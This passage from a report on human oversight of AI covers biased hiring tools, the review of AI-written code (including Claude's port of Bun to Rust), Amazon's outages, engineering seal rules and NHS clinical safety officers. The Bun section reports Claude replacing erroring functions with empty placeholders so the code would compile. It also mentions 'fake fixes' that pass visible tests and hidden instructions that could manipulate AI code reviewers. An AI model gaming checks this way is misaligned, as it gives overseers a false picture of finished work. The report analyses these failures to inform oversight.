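- Severely biased recommendations included only White candidates for high-status jobs and only non-White candidates for low-status jobs, or the reverse.

Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time. Moderate bias in the recommendations also biased their choices. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were sometimes influenced by them.

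The American experiment's 90% is not comparable with the European experiment's 55%. The 55% is the share of individual choices that matched the AI's advice, while the 90% is the probability that more than half of a participant's choices in a round came from the favoured group. Choosing two White candidates and one Black candidate therefore counts as favouring White candidates. The headline of Norton's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (2026) is wrong about both who took part and what the number means.

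The tasks also differed in ways that could affect how willing people were to follow an AI. The Americans chose between similarly qualified candidates, so accepting the recommendations seemed to have no downside. The Europeans had first written down which characteristics they preferred, and the researchers had told them exactly what the AI favoured. Neither experiment can show how much each of these differences mattered.

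Some participants took an implicit association test before they screened the résumés. In these tests, which employers also use in bias training, people sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can, and differences in speed indicate which ideas they associate with each other. This one measured associations between race and social status. Taking it first led participants to select 13% more candidates who did not fit the usual stereotype for the job.

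This is encouraging, but participants took the test right before the task, so it is unclear whether the effect would last until the next hiring round. A 13% increase is also small compared with the effect of the biased recommendations. Participants' test scores did not predict how they responded to the AI, so an employer could not use the test to pick out good overseers.

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people cannot adequately identify and reduce AI bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) offers a more favourable view of recruiters. It scores gender fairness, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, recruiters' selections from them scored 0.791, and recruiters who searched for candidates without the recommendations scored 0.813. The recruiters' review closed about four-fifths of the gap between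 the AI and a manual search. The results were fairest when recruiters reviewed the recommendations and then continued searching on their own.

These findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Wilson and colleagues compared people who used a biased AI with people who used no AI, and found that the AI made people's choices less fair. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* also compared the recruiters' choices with the AI's, and found that the recruiters' choices were fairer. A reviewer can remove much of an AI's bias and still choose less fairly than she would have without the AI.

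### Why a recruiter cannot see the bias in one file

Discrimination is sometimes obvious in a single case. In the European experiment, for instance, the screen could show a minus sign next to "female". But usually it is a difference in how often equally suitable members of two groups succeed, which a single file can't show.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women with equally good qualifications apply for jobs at a company. In each group, 20 are clearly strong, 40 are clearly unsuitable and 40 are borderline. An AI tool recommends a shortlist, and the recruiters accept a recommendation whenever they can see a good reason for it.

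| Applicants | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly strong | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Borderline | 24 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Clearly unsuitable | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| All | 44 of 100 | 32 of 100 |

The recruiters can defend each of these decisions. They rejected one borderline woman because she had never managed a team, and shortlisted a borderline man because he knew the industry, though he had never managed a team either. Both reasons are true and relevant to the job. But women are only 73% as likely as men to reach the shortlist.

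If the recruiters had shortlisted 18 borderline applicants from each group, 38% of the men and 38% of the women would have reached the shortlist. The bias therefore kept six women off the shortlist. Rereading the files would not show which six of the 28 rejected borderline women they were. A recruiter who handled only ten men and ten women might not notice the bias, because by chance the women would do at least as well as the men in more than a third of such batches.

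Under the error formula, none of the 200 decisions is clearly a wrong output that a recruiter should have overridden. Training her to check each file more carefully would help her catch a misread qualification, but not this kind of discrimination. Finding it requires adding up the decisions, which is a task for system-level oversight.

The person who does this also has to account for differences in the groups' qualifications and the jobs they applied for, since these can explain a gap in selection rates without discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues could separate the effect of gender from the effects of education and income because they had 5,520 choices that professionals made without AI, and knew every applicant's characteristics. An employer often has far fewer decisions and less complete records.

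An employer may not know which group an applicant belongs to. Keita, in *Refining Regulation, Policy and Governance for More Effective Mitigation of Intersectional Discrimination*, reports on a panel discussion held in October 2025 by FINDHR, a European research project on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring. EU data protection law gives special protection to information such as ethnicity. An employer can ask applicants to consent to its use, but they may not feel free to refuse someone who could give them a job. The legal researcher Nina Baranowska told the panel that the AI Act's exceptions for using such data applied mainly to testing a tool before use, not to monitoring it afterwards.

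FINDHR's researchers have tried multiparty computation, in which two organisations each hold part of the data and calculate a joint result, such as the selection rate for each ethnic group, without revealing their data to each other. This could protect applicants' privacy, but an ordinary recruiter could not set it up or check that it worked.

### What an HR overseer would have to understand

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a checklist for recruitment systems that use another company's language model, written with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. It covers the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, which gives an idea of how much there is to know about these systems. The checklist is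 mainly for providers, but an HR overseer depends on the answers.

They divide such a system into five stages. For each stage, the table adds a judgement of which checks a recruiter could reasonably do and which need a specialist.

| Stage | What happens | What a recruiter could check | What needs a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The system extracts jobs, dates and skills from a CV | Whether the extracted details match the CV | Whether it makes more mistakes with some layouts or groups |
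| Representation | It turns the text into a list of numbers | Very little | Whether names or other signs of group membership affect the numbers |
| Scoring | It compares the CV with the job description | Whether the job description asks for the right things | Whether scores predict good performance equally well for different groups |
| Shortlisting | It ranks applicants by score | Whether it has ranked suitable people too low | Whether selection rates differ between comparable groups |
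| Final decision | HR staff choose | Whether the reasons are relevant to the job | Whether the reasons or overrides follow a pattern |

The scoring stage shows what a recruiter needs to learn and what she can leave to others. Many systems use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

score = (A · B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

A and B are the lists of numbers for the CV and the job description. To calculate A · B, the system multiplies each number in A by the number in the same position in B and adds the results. If it described every text with just two numbers, one for accounting and one for management, a job description of (4, 3) and a CV of (3, 4) would score (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real systems use far longer lists, and the individual numbers usually have no such simple meaning.

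A recruiter doesn't need to do this calculation, but she needs to know that a score of 0.96 means the CV and the job description are similar texts, not that the applicant has a 96% chance of doing the job well. An applicant who copies phrases from the advertisement may therefore score higher than a better candidate who describes her work in her own words. An hour of training with good examples could probably teach this.

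Shortlisting creates a different problem, because a recruiter who reads only the highest-ranked applications never sees a good candidate the tool ranked too low. She can only correct the opposite error, by rejecting a poor candidate it ranked too high. She could find some of the missed candidates by reading a random sample of the rejected applications, ideally without seeing their scores. This takes ordinary HR skills, but the employer has to allow time for it. If the tool rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants, reading 5% of the rejected applications for four minutes each takes three hours.

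An ordinary HR job can include checking extracted details, judging whether a requirement is relevant, sampling rejected applications, recording reasons for overrides and reporting suspicious patterns. A recruiter with the training, time and authority that Article 26 requires could do all of this. She also knows things about the job and employment law that a data specialist may not.

Recruiters are not well placed to test how a language model represents CVs, compare selection rates fairly or judge a provider's technical documents. These tasks require statistical, programming or legal knowledge that recruiters do not normally need, and access to data that they usually should not have. A large employer might already have an HR analyst who can compare the rates, but a small one would probably have to rely on the provider or an outside auditor.

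FINDHR's toolkit for HR professionals, *Just hiring*, has chapters on duties under the AI Act, on using sensitive data to monitor for discrimination, and on algorithmic impact assessments, which examine a tool's risks before and during use. This knowledge is useful to whoever decides whether to buy a tool, but it would be unrealistic to expect every recruiter to apply it while filling vacancies.

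Even a specialist may lack the necessary information. Punzi and colleagues explain that the company selling a recruitment system may not know enough about the language model inside it, because the model's developer keeps the details secret. Older tools that count matching keywords are easier to inspect but worse at recognising when two phrases mean the same thing. An employer using a closed model can still test how the whole system treats different groups of applicants, but may not be able to find out why.

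## Whether engineers can check AI-written code and designs

Engineers, unlike recruiters, can often run an AI's output to see whether it works. But AI systems can now write far more code than anyone can read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026, he had Anthropic's model Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, supervised by one engineer, and finished in 11 days.

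Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in presenting the project as a success. He also describes its failures in detail.

### The reading that nobody could do

Suppose a careful reviewer reads 400 lines of code an hour. To read the equivalent of the original program while Claude was translating it, she would have had to keep up this pace:

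535,496 lines ÷ 11 days ≈ 48,700 lines a day

48,700 lines ÷ 400 lines an hour ≈ 122 hours of reading a day

That is full-time work for 15 people, including weekends. The assumed speed is rough because it comes from a time limit, and reading speed was not measured. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers up to 10 minutes for files that averaged 77 lines, or about 460 lines an hour. But the conclusion hardly depends on the exact speed, because one person reading day and night would have had to read about 2,000 lines an hour.

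The finished change added 1,009,272 lines, nearly twice the original count. Reading it once at 400 lines an hour would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Comparing each part with the Zig version would take even longer.

### What replaced line-by-line reading

Sumner read "a lot of the code" himself, side by side with the original. For the rest, he relied on several kinds of automated checks and on supervising the process that produced the code.

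Before the translation began, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. During the translation, one copy of Claude wrote each piece of code and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers didn't see the writer's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume the code was wrong and find out why. The compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, then rejected the code in about 16,000 places, and Claude worked through the errors.

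Bun already had a large test suite, which made almost 1.4 million checks of the program's behaviour on one operating system. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could test the new version exactly as they had tested the old one. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on every supported platform and he had made sure the tests were really running.

The last check was a staged release. Volunteers could install an early "canary" version, and Anthropic put the new Bun into its own product, Claude Code, in June. Willison (2026) found it in the copy of Claude Code on his computer in July, when Bun's latest official release was still the Zig version.

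| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Mismatched types and many memory errors | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
| Test suite | Changes in any behaviour that a test covers | Situations that nobody wrote a test for |
| Comparison with the old code | Departures from the original | Faults the original already had, and lines that look alike but behave differently |
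| AI reviewers | Plausible code with a hidden fault | Faults that the writer and reviewers both overlook |
| Staged release | Failures on real users' projects | Rare failures, and those that users don't notice or report |

One check missed some faults that another caught. In one case, Claude's code called a software library function to close a connection, then immediately released the connection's memory. The library closes the connection a moment later, so it would have used memory that had already been released. The compiler accepted this code, but an AI reviewer found the fault.

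Other faults got past every check before the merge. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, all of which his team has fixed. In one case, Claude translated a Zig safety check into a Rust check that looks almost the same. But Rust removes this kind of check from the version that users receive, and the line also contained a step that the program needed, so the feature worked for developers but failed for users. A tired human comparing the two lines might well have approved them too.

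A person reading the code would have been more likely to catch another regression. Claude had set a size limit to a placeholder value and said so in a comment, but nobody replaced it. The new version could handle only about 270,000 file names, down from 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The lower limit also exposed a counting error that Claude had copied from the Zig code.

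The AI also found ways to satisfy an instruction without doing the work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He noticed because he was watching the output, and changed the instructions so that the reviewers would reject such workarounds. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger in security work, the "fake fix", which passes the visible tests but leaves the flaw in place. It proposes keeping some tests hidden until the end. In the Bun port, Claude could see the tests and kept working until they passed, so passing them was weaker evidence than passing hidden tests would have been. The team later ran the parts of Bun that read files and code on 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which added some protection and led to about 15 fixes.

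If the checks fail independently, their miss rates multiply:

faults left = faults written × share missed by tests × share missed by AI reviewers × share missed in the staged release

Suppose AI-written code contains 1,000 faults. The tests miss 5% of them, the AI reviewers miss 40% of those the tests missed, and the early users miss half of those still left. Ten faults remain. If the reviewers tend to overlook the same faults as the tests and miss 80% instead of 40%, 20 faults remain.

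That assumption of independence is doubtful when the same model writes and reviews the code, as Claude did for Bun. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents should take over code review from people, but concedes that a model may miss the kind of security flaw it tends to write. It recommends requiring several different models to agree and using specialised models for security. It also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions in the code to manipulate an AI reviewer, a problem with no complete solution yet.

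Bun was unusually well suited to this approach because it had a working original to copy, a huge test suite and a supervisor who had known the program from the start. A team that asks an AI for a new feature has no old version to compare it with, and often has to write the tests too. If the same AI misunderstands the request and writes both the code and the tests, the code can pass every test and still do the wrong thing.

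### How developers review AI-written code

Ordinary software teams, which rarely face a million new lines at once, also review less of their code as AI writes more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed. By April 2026, the company had roughly reached the target and was labelling about 90% of changes as AI-written.

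| Measure | Earlier share of changes | Share by the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer left a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| People approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 changes the company used to make, it now made 310. On that scale, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99, and the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to 65. Reviewers were doing more work than before, but far too little to keep up with the growth in changes.

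People could probably still have read this much code, unlike the Bun port. The average developer made 44 changes in April 2026, and the median change was 61 lines long. If every change were that size, reading one developer's output at 400 lines an hour would take about seven hours a month. The true figure is higher because some changes are much larger than the median. Even so, the company could have kept much more human review if it had set aside the time. Its target rewarded completed changes, much as Robodebt's targets rewarded debt notices.

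It is less clear whether quality suffered. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they did not measure defects, service failures or how hard the code will be to maintain, and an undetected security flaw would not show up in their figures.

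The reviews that did take place were not careless. After the target was set, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than comparable changes to go from first human review to completion and drew about 9% more human comments, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites another study that found more rounds for AI-written code, so the extra work may depend on the team and the tool.

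Open-source projects keep public records of code reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 changes that AI agents proposed to popular open-source projects. About 61% had no recorded review. Only AI agents reviewed another 23%, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. Some people may have read a change without commenting, so the share that nobody read is probably lower than 61%.

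Reviewers may check AI-assisted code less carefully when a person submits it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes that a person made with AI help closed without an explicit review. Of the accepted changes from people who did not already own any of the project's code, 87% received no human feedback. By contrast, only 1.3% of changes made by AI alone closed without any comment or review. This suggests that reviewers trust the person who submits the code, even though that person may not have read it either. The 1.3% is far below the 61% in the other data, perhaps because the two studies covered different projects and counted reviews differently.

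Khojah and colleagues tested whether an AI label alone changes how people review code. They asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short files, all written by people, with some passages labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% when the code was complex. But their eyes moved across the code in steps of about the same length, which the researchers treat as a sign that the reviewers were no more thorough. Most said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria.

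The files in this experiment contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to score how many the reviewers missed. The studies of real projects do not measure this either. Software research therefore offers good evidence on how much code people review, but much weaker evidence on the wrong-acceptance rate, which the radiology experiments measured directly.

### Extra sign-off after Amazon's outages

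An employer can respond to failures by requiring a more senior person to approve AI-assisted work. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe failures in a week, one of which stopped shoppers from checking out for about six hours. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false.

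Other reports describe stricter checks that were not limited to AI. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report on internal documents that promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" on 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before it went live. None of these reports gives results, so we can't tell from this episode whether extra approvals prevent outages.

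By Amazon's account, approval of AI-written code would not have helped, because none of the incidents involved such code. Amazon states that only one involved an AI tool, and that an engineer in that case followed bad advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its systems for letting one person's mistake spread so widely. If that is right, limiting how much a single change can affect would protect the site better than requiring another approval, and would also work against mistakes that don't involve AI.

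A senior reviewer can still catch design errors that a junior engineer would not recognise. But each required approval adds work for the people with the least spare time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer's approvals without comments roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. Requiring sign-off without giving reviewers more time could simply produce more approvals without comments.

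### What licensed engineers must do before they seal a design

Most software developers need no licence, but in the United States a licensed engineer must put a personal seal on many designs that affect public safety, such as plans for bridges or water systems. The engineer may seal only work over which they had "responsible charge", meaning they directed and controlled the work as well as checking it.

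The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has an ethics board that applies such rules to example cases. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* concerns an experienced environmental engineer who used AI for two jobs after the mentor who had reviewed her work retired. For a report on groundwater pollution, she checked the main facts against professional journals and revised the text. For a set of construction plans, she used a drafting tool that was new to her and gave the results only a cursory review. The client found that dimensions in the plans did not line up and that safety features required by local rules were missing.

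The board accepted how she checked the report, but faulted her for giving the client's private information to the AI software without permission and for leaving out citations. It ruled that using AI to draft the plans was acceptable, but that she acted unethically by sealing them without being in responsible charge.

NSPE defines an engineer in responsible charge as one who takes part in the work "from conception to completion". Reviewing finished drawings is not enough if the engineer wasn't involved in the design. The board compares AI to an engineering intern. The engineer must set guidelines and limits for the solution, question and understand the output, and accept it only when it meets professional standards. AI-generated work needs at least as much scrutiny as a person's work.

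State regulators set the binding rules. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) holds engineers fully responsible for their work, however much AI contributed to it. Engineers must also keep detailed records, including calculations, drawings, and the AI's inputs and outputs, to show that they were in charge. A training summary of the state's rule from its transport department (NCDOT, 2026) adds that engineers must have full professional knowledge of the work, have the authority to change or reject it throughout its development, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

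These requirements demand much more than a final approval. They also give a sealing engineer some of what the overseers in earlier cases lacked, namely the authority to reject work and a strong personal reason to use it. But none of them specifies how many hours of checking are enough, or what share of a design she must recalculate herself. A client who presses for a low price and a quick result can still leave her too little time to check the work.

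NSPE (2023) wants to extend this approach to AI itself, by holding people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to the same standards as licensed engineers. That would give them professional duties and something to lose. It would not by itself ensure that they understood AI, because licensing in civil engineering does not test whether someone can recognise a flawed evaluation of a language model.

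### Whether the responsible person understands the work

Sumner's supervision of the Bun port was close to responsible charge in some ways. He was involved from the first plan to the final approval, set the rules, rejected poor solutions and could stop the work at any time. But he probably could not have explained every line of the result. He argues that the Rust code follows the Zig code so closely that anyone who understands the original also understands the translation. This is a reasonable argument for a translation, but it would not apply to a program that an AI designed from scratch.

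At companies that build AI, the person in charge may understand much less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Using AI may also make people worse at reading code, as it did for developers learning a new programming library in a randomised experiment that the paper cites.

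They propose testing understanding directly. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it for up to about 90 minutes. Those people could use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers. For each important aspect, at least one of them would have to explain how the work was designed, what the code does and how it can fail. If none could, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that work until it had fixed the problem.

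An auditor would need to examine only a sample. If a share q of all work would fail the audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in n randomly chosen audits is:

chance of finding a failure = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The method is therefore good at detecting when a whole department has stopped understanding its work, but it is likely to miss a single badly understood change. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors also look for warning signs, such as large changes with little human review.

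No company has yet tested whether such audits reduce faults. An engineer who can explain a design may still have missed an error in it, and a company racing competitors has little reason to let an auditor stop its releases. But an audit would show whether engineers can explain the work they approved, which a log of approvals cannot show because a person can approve a change without reading it. It would also give licensing boards a practical way to check responsible charge.

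### How engineers compare with doctors and recruiters

Software engineers can often check AI-written code in minutes by running a test, and they can repeat the test after every change. Much of the checking therefore does not depend on the engineer staying alert, which makes automation bias less dangerous for faults that a test covers. In contrast, a radiologist may wait months to learn whether she was right to overrule an AI tool, and a recruiter may never learn what a rejected applicant would have achieved.

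Engineers who design physical structures have less of this advantage. They can check a bridge design with calculations and simulations, but they cannot build the bridge repeatedly to test it. The safety features missing in the NSPE case resemble the omissions that made up most of the severe errors in AI medical advice. An engineer can notice such omissions only if she knows what the design should include or has a list of requirements to check it against.

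Software tests can also miss omissions, because they check only what someone thought to specify. When AI writes more code than people can read, engineers' judgement matters most in deciding what to test, which parts a person must still read, and how many users should get a new version first. These are system-level decisions, but they require detailed technical knowledge. An AI risk manager who could not read code could have confirmed that Bun's tests passed, but would probably not have recognised the empty functions that Claude wrote to make the program compile.

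## What NHS clinical safety officers show about a dedicated role

One way to get risk managers who understand the work is to train members of the profession in risk management and make them responsible for the software their colleagues use. England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried this since 2009 with clinical safety officers, clinicians who assess and manage the risks that health software poses to patients. This software ranges from electronic patient records to AI tools, and most of the officers' work is system-level oversight.

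The results look poor. In 2025, about 70% of the technologies that NHS organisations reported had no documented safety assurance. But the average organisation had only about one full-time officer for roughly 80 technologies, and officers typically had other duties. The rules require a named officer but don't require that person to be dedicated to the role, so England has tested only a weak form of a dedicated role.

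### What the two standards require

Standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other care organisations that use it. Flashman (2026), in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, says they together require a named clinical safety officer, a hazard log, a clinical safety case, and a documented decision about how much remaining risk the organisation will accept on its patients' behalf. The hazard log lists the ways the software could harm someone and the measures against each. The safety case is the collected evidence that the software is safe enough to use.

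Take an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. A patient with arthritis takes the drug methotrexate once a week, but the draft says "daily". A software tester might see a one-word mistake. A clinician knows that taking methotrexate every day can be fatal. A simplified entry in the hospital's hazard log might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
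| Hazard | The draft note gives the wrong dose or frequency for a drug |
| Possible harm | Another clinician prescribes methotrexate daily, and the patient dies |
| Causes | Background noise, or a software update that changes how the scribe summarises doses |
| Controls | The doctor checks every draft, the prescribing system warns about daily methotrexate, and a pharmacist audits a sample of notes |
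| Remaining risk | How severe the harm would be, and how likely it still is with these controls |
| Decision | Accept the risk, add more controls or do not use the scribe |

The remaining risk depends heavily on how well doctors check the drafts. Suppose a hospital produces 20,000 AI-drafted notes a month and one in 200 contains a dangerous error. If doctors miss a tenth of these 100 errors, 10 stay in the records each month, and if they miss half, 50 do. An officer who writes "the doctor will check" in the log is relying on a low wrong-acceptance rate, and the trials with radiologists and physicians suggest that she should measure that rate first.

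A manufacturer can give the same safety case to every customer, but each care organisation has to make its own assessment under DCB0160. A scribe that works well in a quiet clinic may transcribe speech less accurately in a crowded emergency department. The organisation also has to manage risks after deployment, including those from updating the software and taking it out of use. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells organisations not to adopt a technology that does not meet the standards.

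The legal duty is weaker than this suggests. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, care organisations must "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which date from 2018. Parliament has since created a stricter duty to comply with such standards, which took effect in July 2025, and a further change in February 2026 allowed that duty to cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers only when it revises the two standards. A hospital could perhaps lawfully depart from the current versions if it had considered them and had a good reason, but a hospital that keeps no record of its software could hardly argue that it had met those conditions.

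### Who can be an officer

A clinical safety officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*. In its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), the consultancy Safehand considers this one of the standards' main strengths, arguing that clinicians think harder about a doubtful product when they have to approve its safety documents personally. Safehand also finds the wording ambiguous, because the standard requires registration with an "appropriate professional body" relevant to the officer's training and experience.

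Clinical safety officers' training in risk management typically takes 9 to 12 hours, much of it in online modules that they work through alone, according to *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025). The physicians in the first Lahore trial had 20 hours of training on language models alone, and still did much worse when some of the AI's advice was wrong. An officer has a different task and more time to think than a physician with a patient waiting. But 12 hours is very little time to learn to analyse hazards, write a safety case and judge a manufacturer's evidence, even before AI adds questions about drift and error rates in different groups of patients.

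In the experience of Oskrochi and colleagues, good officers understand the technology, have enough clinical experience to predict how it will affect care, and are confident enough to challenge senior managers in the middle of a purchase if they have to. Top management, not the officer, is accountable for the software an organisation deploys. An officer can therefore make a convincing case against a product and still be overruled, so a hospital that wants real system-level oversight also has to decide whether the officer can stop a deployment or only advise against it.

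### What the freedom-of-information study found

Nobody monitors compliance with the standards centrally, so Oskrochi and colleagues used freedom-of-information requests to measure it. In February and March 2025, they asked 239 NHS organisations how many digital health technologies they used and how many had safety cases under each standard. Most of the organisations were NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The rest were integrated care boards, which plan and pay for care in an area. A technology counted as fully assured if the organisation had two safety case reports, the manufacturer's and its own.

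The researchers received 204 replies, and 178 organisations reported how many technologies they used, 14,747 in total. A product that 50 trusts use counts 50 times, because each trust has to assess its own use of it.

| Documented assurance | Share of technologies |
|---|---|
| Both standards | 17.3% |
| Only DCB0129 (manufacturer) | 8.7% |
| Only DCB0160 (care organisation) | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

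The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because not every organisation answered every question. For the same reason, the widely reported figure of more than 10,000 technologies without assurance is an extrapolation. Organisations that gave complete answers reported that 5,982 of their 8,536 technologies lacked assurance, and the researchers applied roughly that share to the full total.

The median organisation had fully assured 25.6% of its technologies. This is higher than the overall 17.3% because organisations with a lot of software tended to have assured a smaller share of it. Thirteen organisations reported that all their technologies were fully assured, and 16 reported that none were. Eight of the 13 were care boards, which typically use only a few technologies, but one organisation had fully assured 50.

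Organisations differed in what they counted. One trust reported 1,115 technologies, while others reported only three. One organisation thought the standards covered only its "five core" patient record systems. This makes comparisons between organisations unreliable, because a trust that overlooks most of its software can look more compliant than one that counts everything. Undercounting also means the true number of unassured technologies is probably higher than the study suggests.

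In August 2026, the same researchers published a follow-up on the reasons for these results. The press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, gives slightly different totals for the original survey.

| | Oskrochi and colleagues | BMJ Group |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations asked | 239 | 239 |
| Organisations that replied | 204 | 211 |
| Technologies reported | 14,747 | 14,848 |
| No documented assurance | 70.1% | 70% |
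| Fully assured | 17.3% | 17% |

Late replies might explain the higher totals. The difference in the number of technologies is less than 1%, too small to affect any conclusion.

### How much time officers have

The follow-up used answers from 163 organisations about their officers' working hours. On average, each had the equivalent of about one full-time officer, with 1.3 in NHS trusts and 0.4 in care boards. Combining these averages with the 2025 counts gives a rough workload:

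technologies per officer = average number of technologies ÷ average number of full-time officers

| Organisations | Average number of technologies | Full-time officers | Technologies per full-time officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8 | about 1 | about 83 |
| NHS trusts | 107.1 | 1.3 | about 82 |
| Integrated care boards | 8.1 | 0.4 | about 20 |

With 220 working days a year, an officer in a trust would have less than three days for each technology. In that time she would have to assess new software, review updates, investigate incidents and keep the documents current.

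These ratios could be quite inaccurate. The two averages come from overlapping but different sets of organisations, and a few very large trusts raise the average number of technologies. A trust with the median number, 49, and 1.3 officers would have about 38 per officer. A simple appointment-reminder system needs far less work than a new patient record system, and stable software may need little attention in some years. But organisations probably overlooked some software, and their written comments suggested that the officers' hours were overstated because most officers had other duties.

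About 78% of technologies had no DCB0160 safety case, which would be about 84 in an average trust. Even if each assessment took only 10 days, 1.3 full-time officers would need almost three years to clear this backlog, without assessing anything new.

Eleven organisations had made the officer's work part of a senior leader's job, such as chief nurse or associate medical director. This gives the officer the authority to challenge colleagues, but the researchers point out that senior leaders have the least time for the work and so gain little practice in it. A full-time officer lower in the hierarchy would have more time and practice but less authority.

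The researchers identified four causes of poor compliance, which they believe reinforce one another:

- Organisations did not understand the standards properly.
- They lacked basic governance, such as a central register of their software.
- Their processes for checking products did not work well.
- They treated the officer's role as an extra duty for existing staff instead of a profession.

Some replies to the original survey illustrate these causes. One organisation did not ask for DCB0129 documents when it bought software, because suppliers "should provide this by default", and did not record whether they had. Another said its clinical safety process began only in 2022. Others refused to answer on grounds meant for preventing crime or protecting health and safety, which the researchers take as a sign that these organisations misunderstood the term "clinical safety".

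Lack of officer time cannot fully explain why hospitals lacked evidence of assurance for most technologies. They had evidence of DCB0129 assurance for about 26% of technologies and of DCB0160 assurance for about 22%. To meet DCB0160, an officer has to carry out an assessment and write a safety case, but to show that a product meets DCB0129, the hospital mainly has to ask the manufacturer for a document, read it and file it. If officers' time were the main obstacle, the DCB0129 figure should be much higher than the DCB0160 figure. Hiring more officers would therefore help much less in a hospital whose buyers never ask for the manufacturer's safety case.

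### Missing documents and harm to patients

Neither study measured how many patients came to harm, and a product's documents can be complete or missing whether or not it is safe. Oskrochi and colleagues acknowledge that some safety cases are barely edited templates, copies from other organisations, or documents that nobody updated after the software changed. The share of software with a careful assessment is therefore probably lower than the 17.3% that has the right documents.

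The officers' own professional council, the Digital Health Networks CSO Council, argued in 2024 that old systems which have run for many years without problems are probably less risky. This is plausible for faults that staff would notice. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that some faults do harm for years before anyone finds them:

- A fault in England's breast screening IT system affected 122,000 women over nine years.
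- Coding errors in software that used QRISK2, a calculator of heart disease risk, gave at least 260,000 people a wrong score over seven years.
- An electronic record system sent referrals and other orders to the wrong place, and at least 149 patients came to harm.

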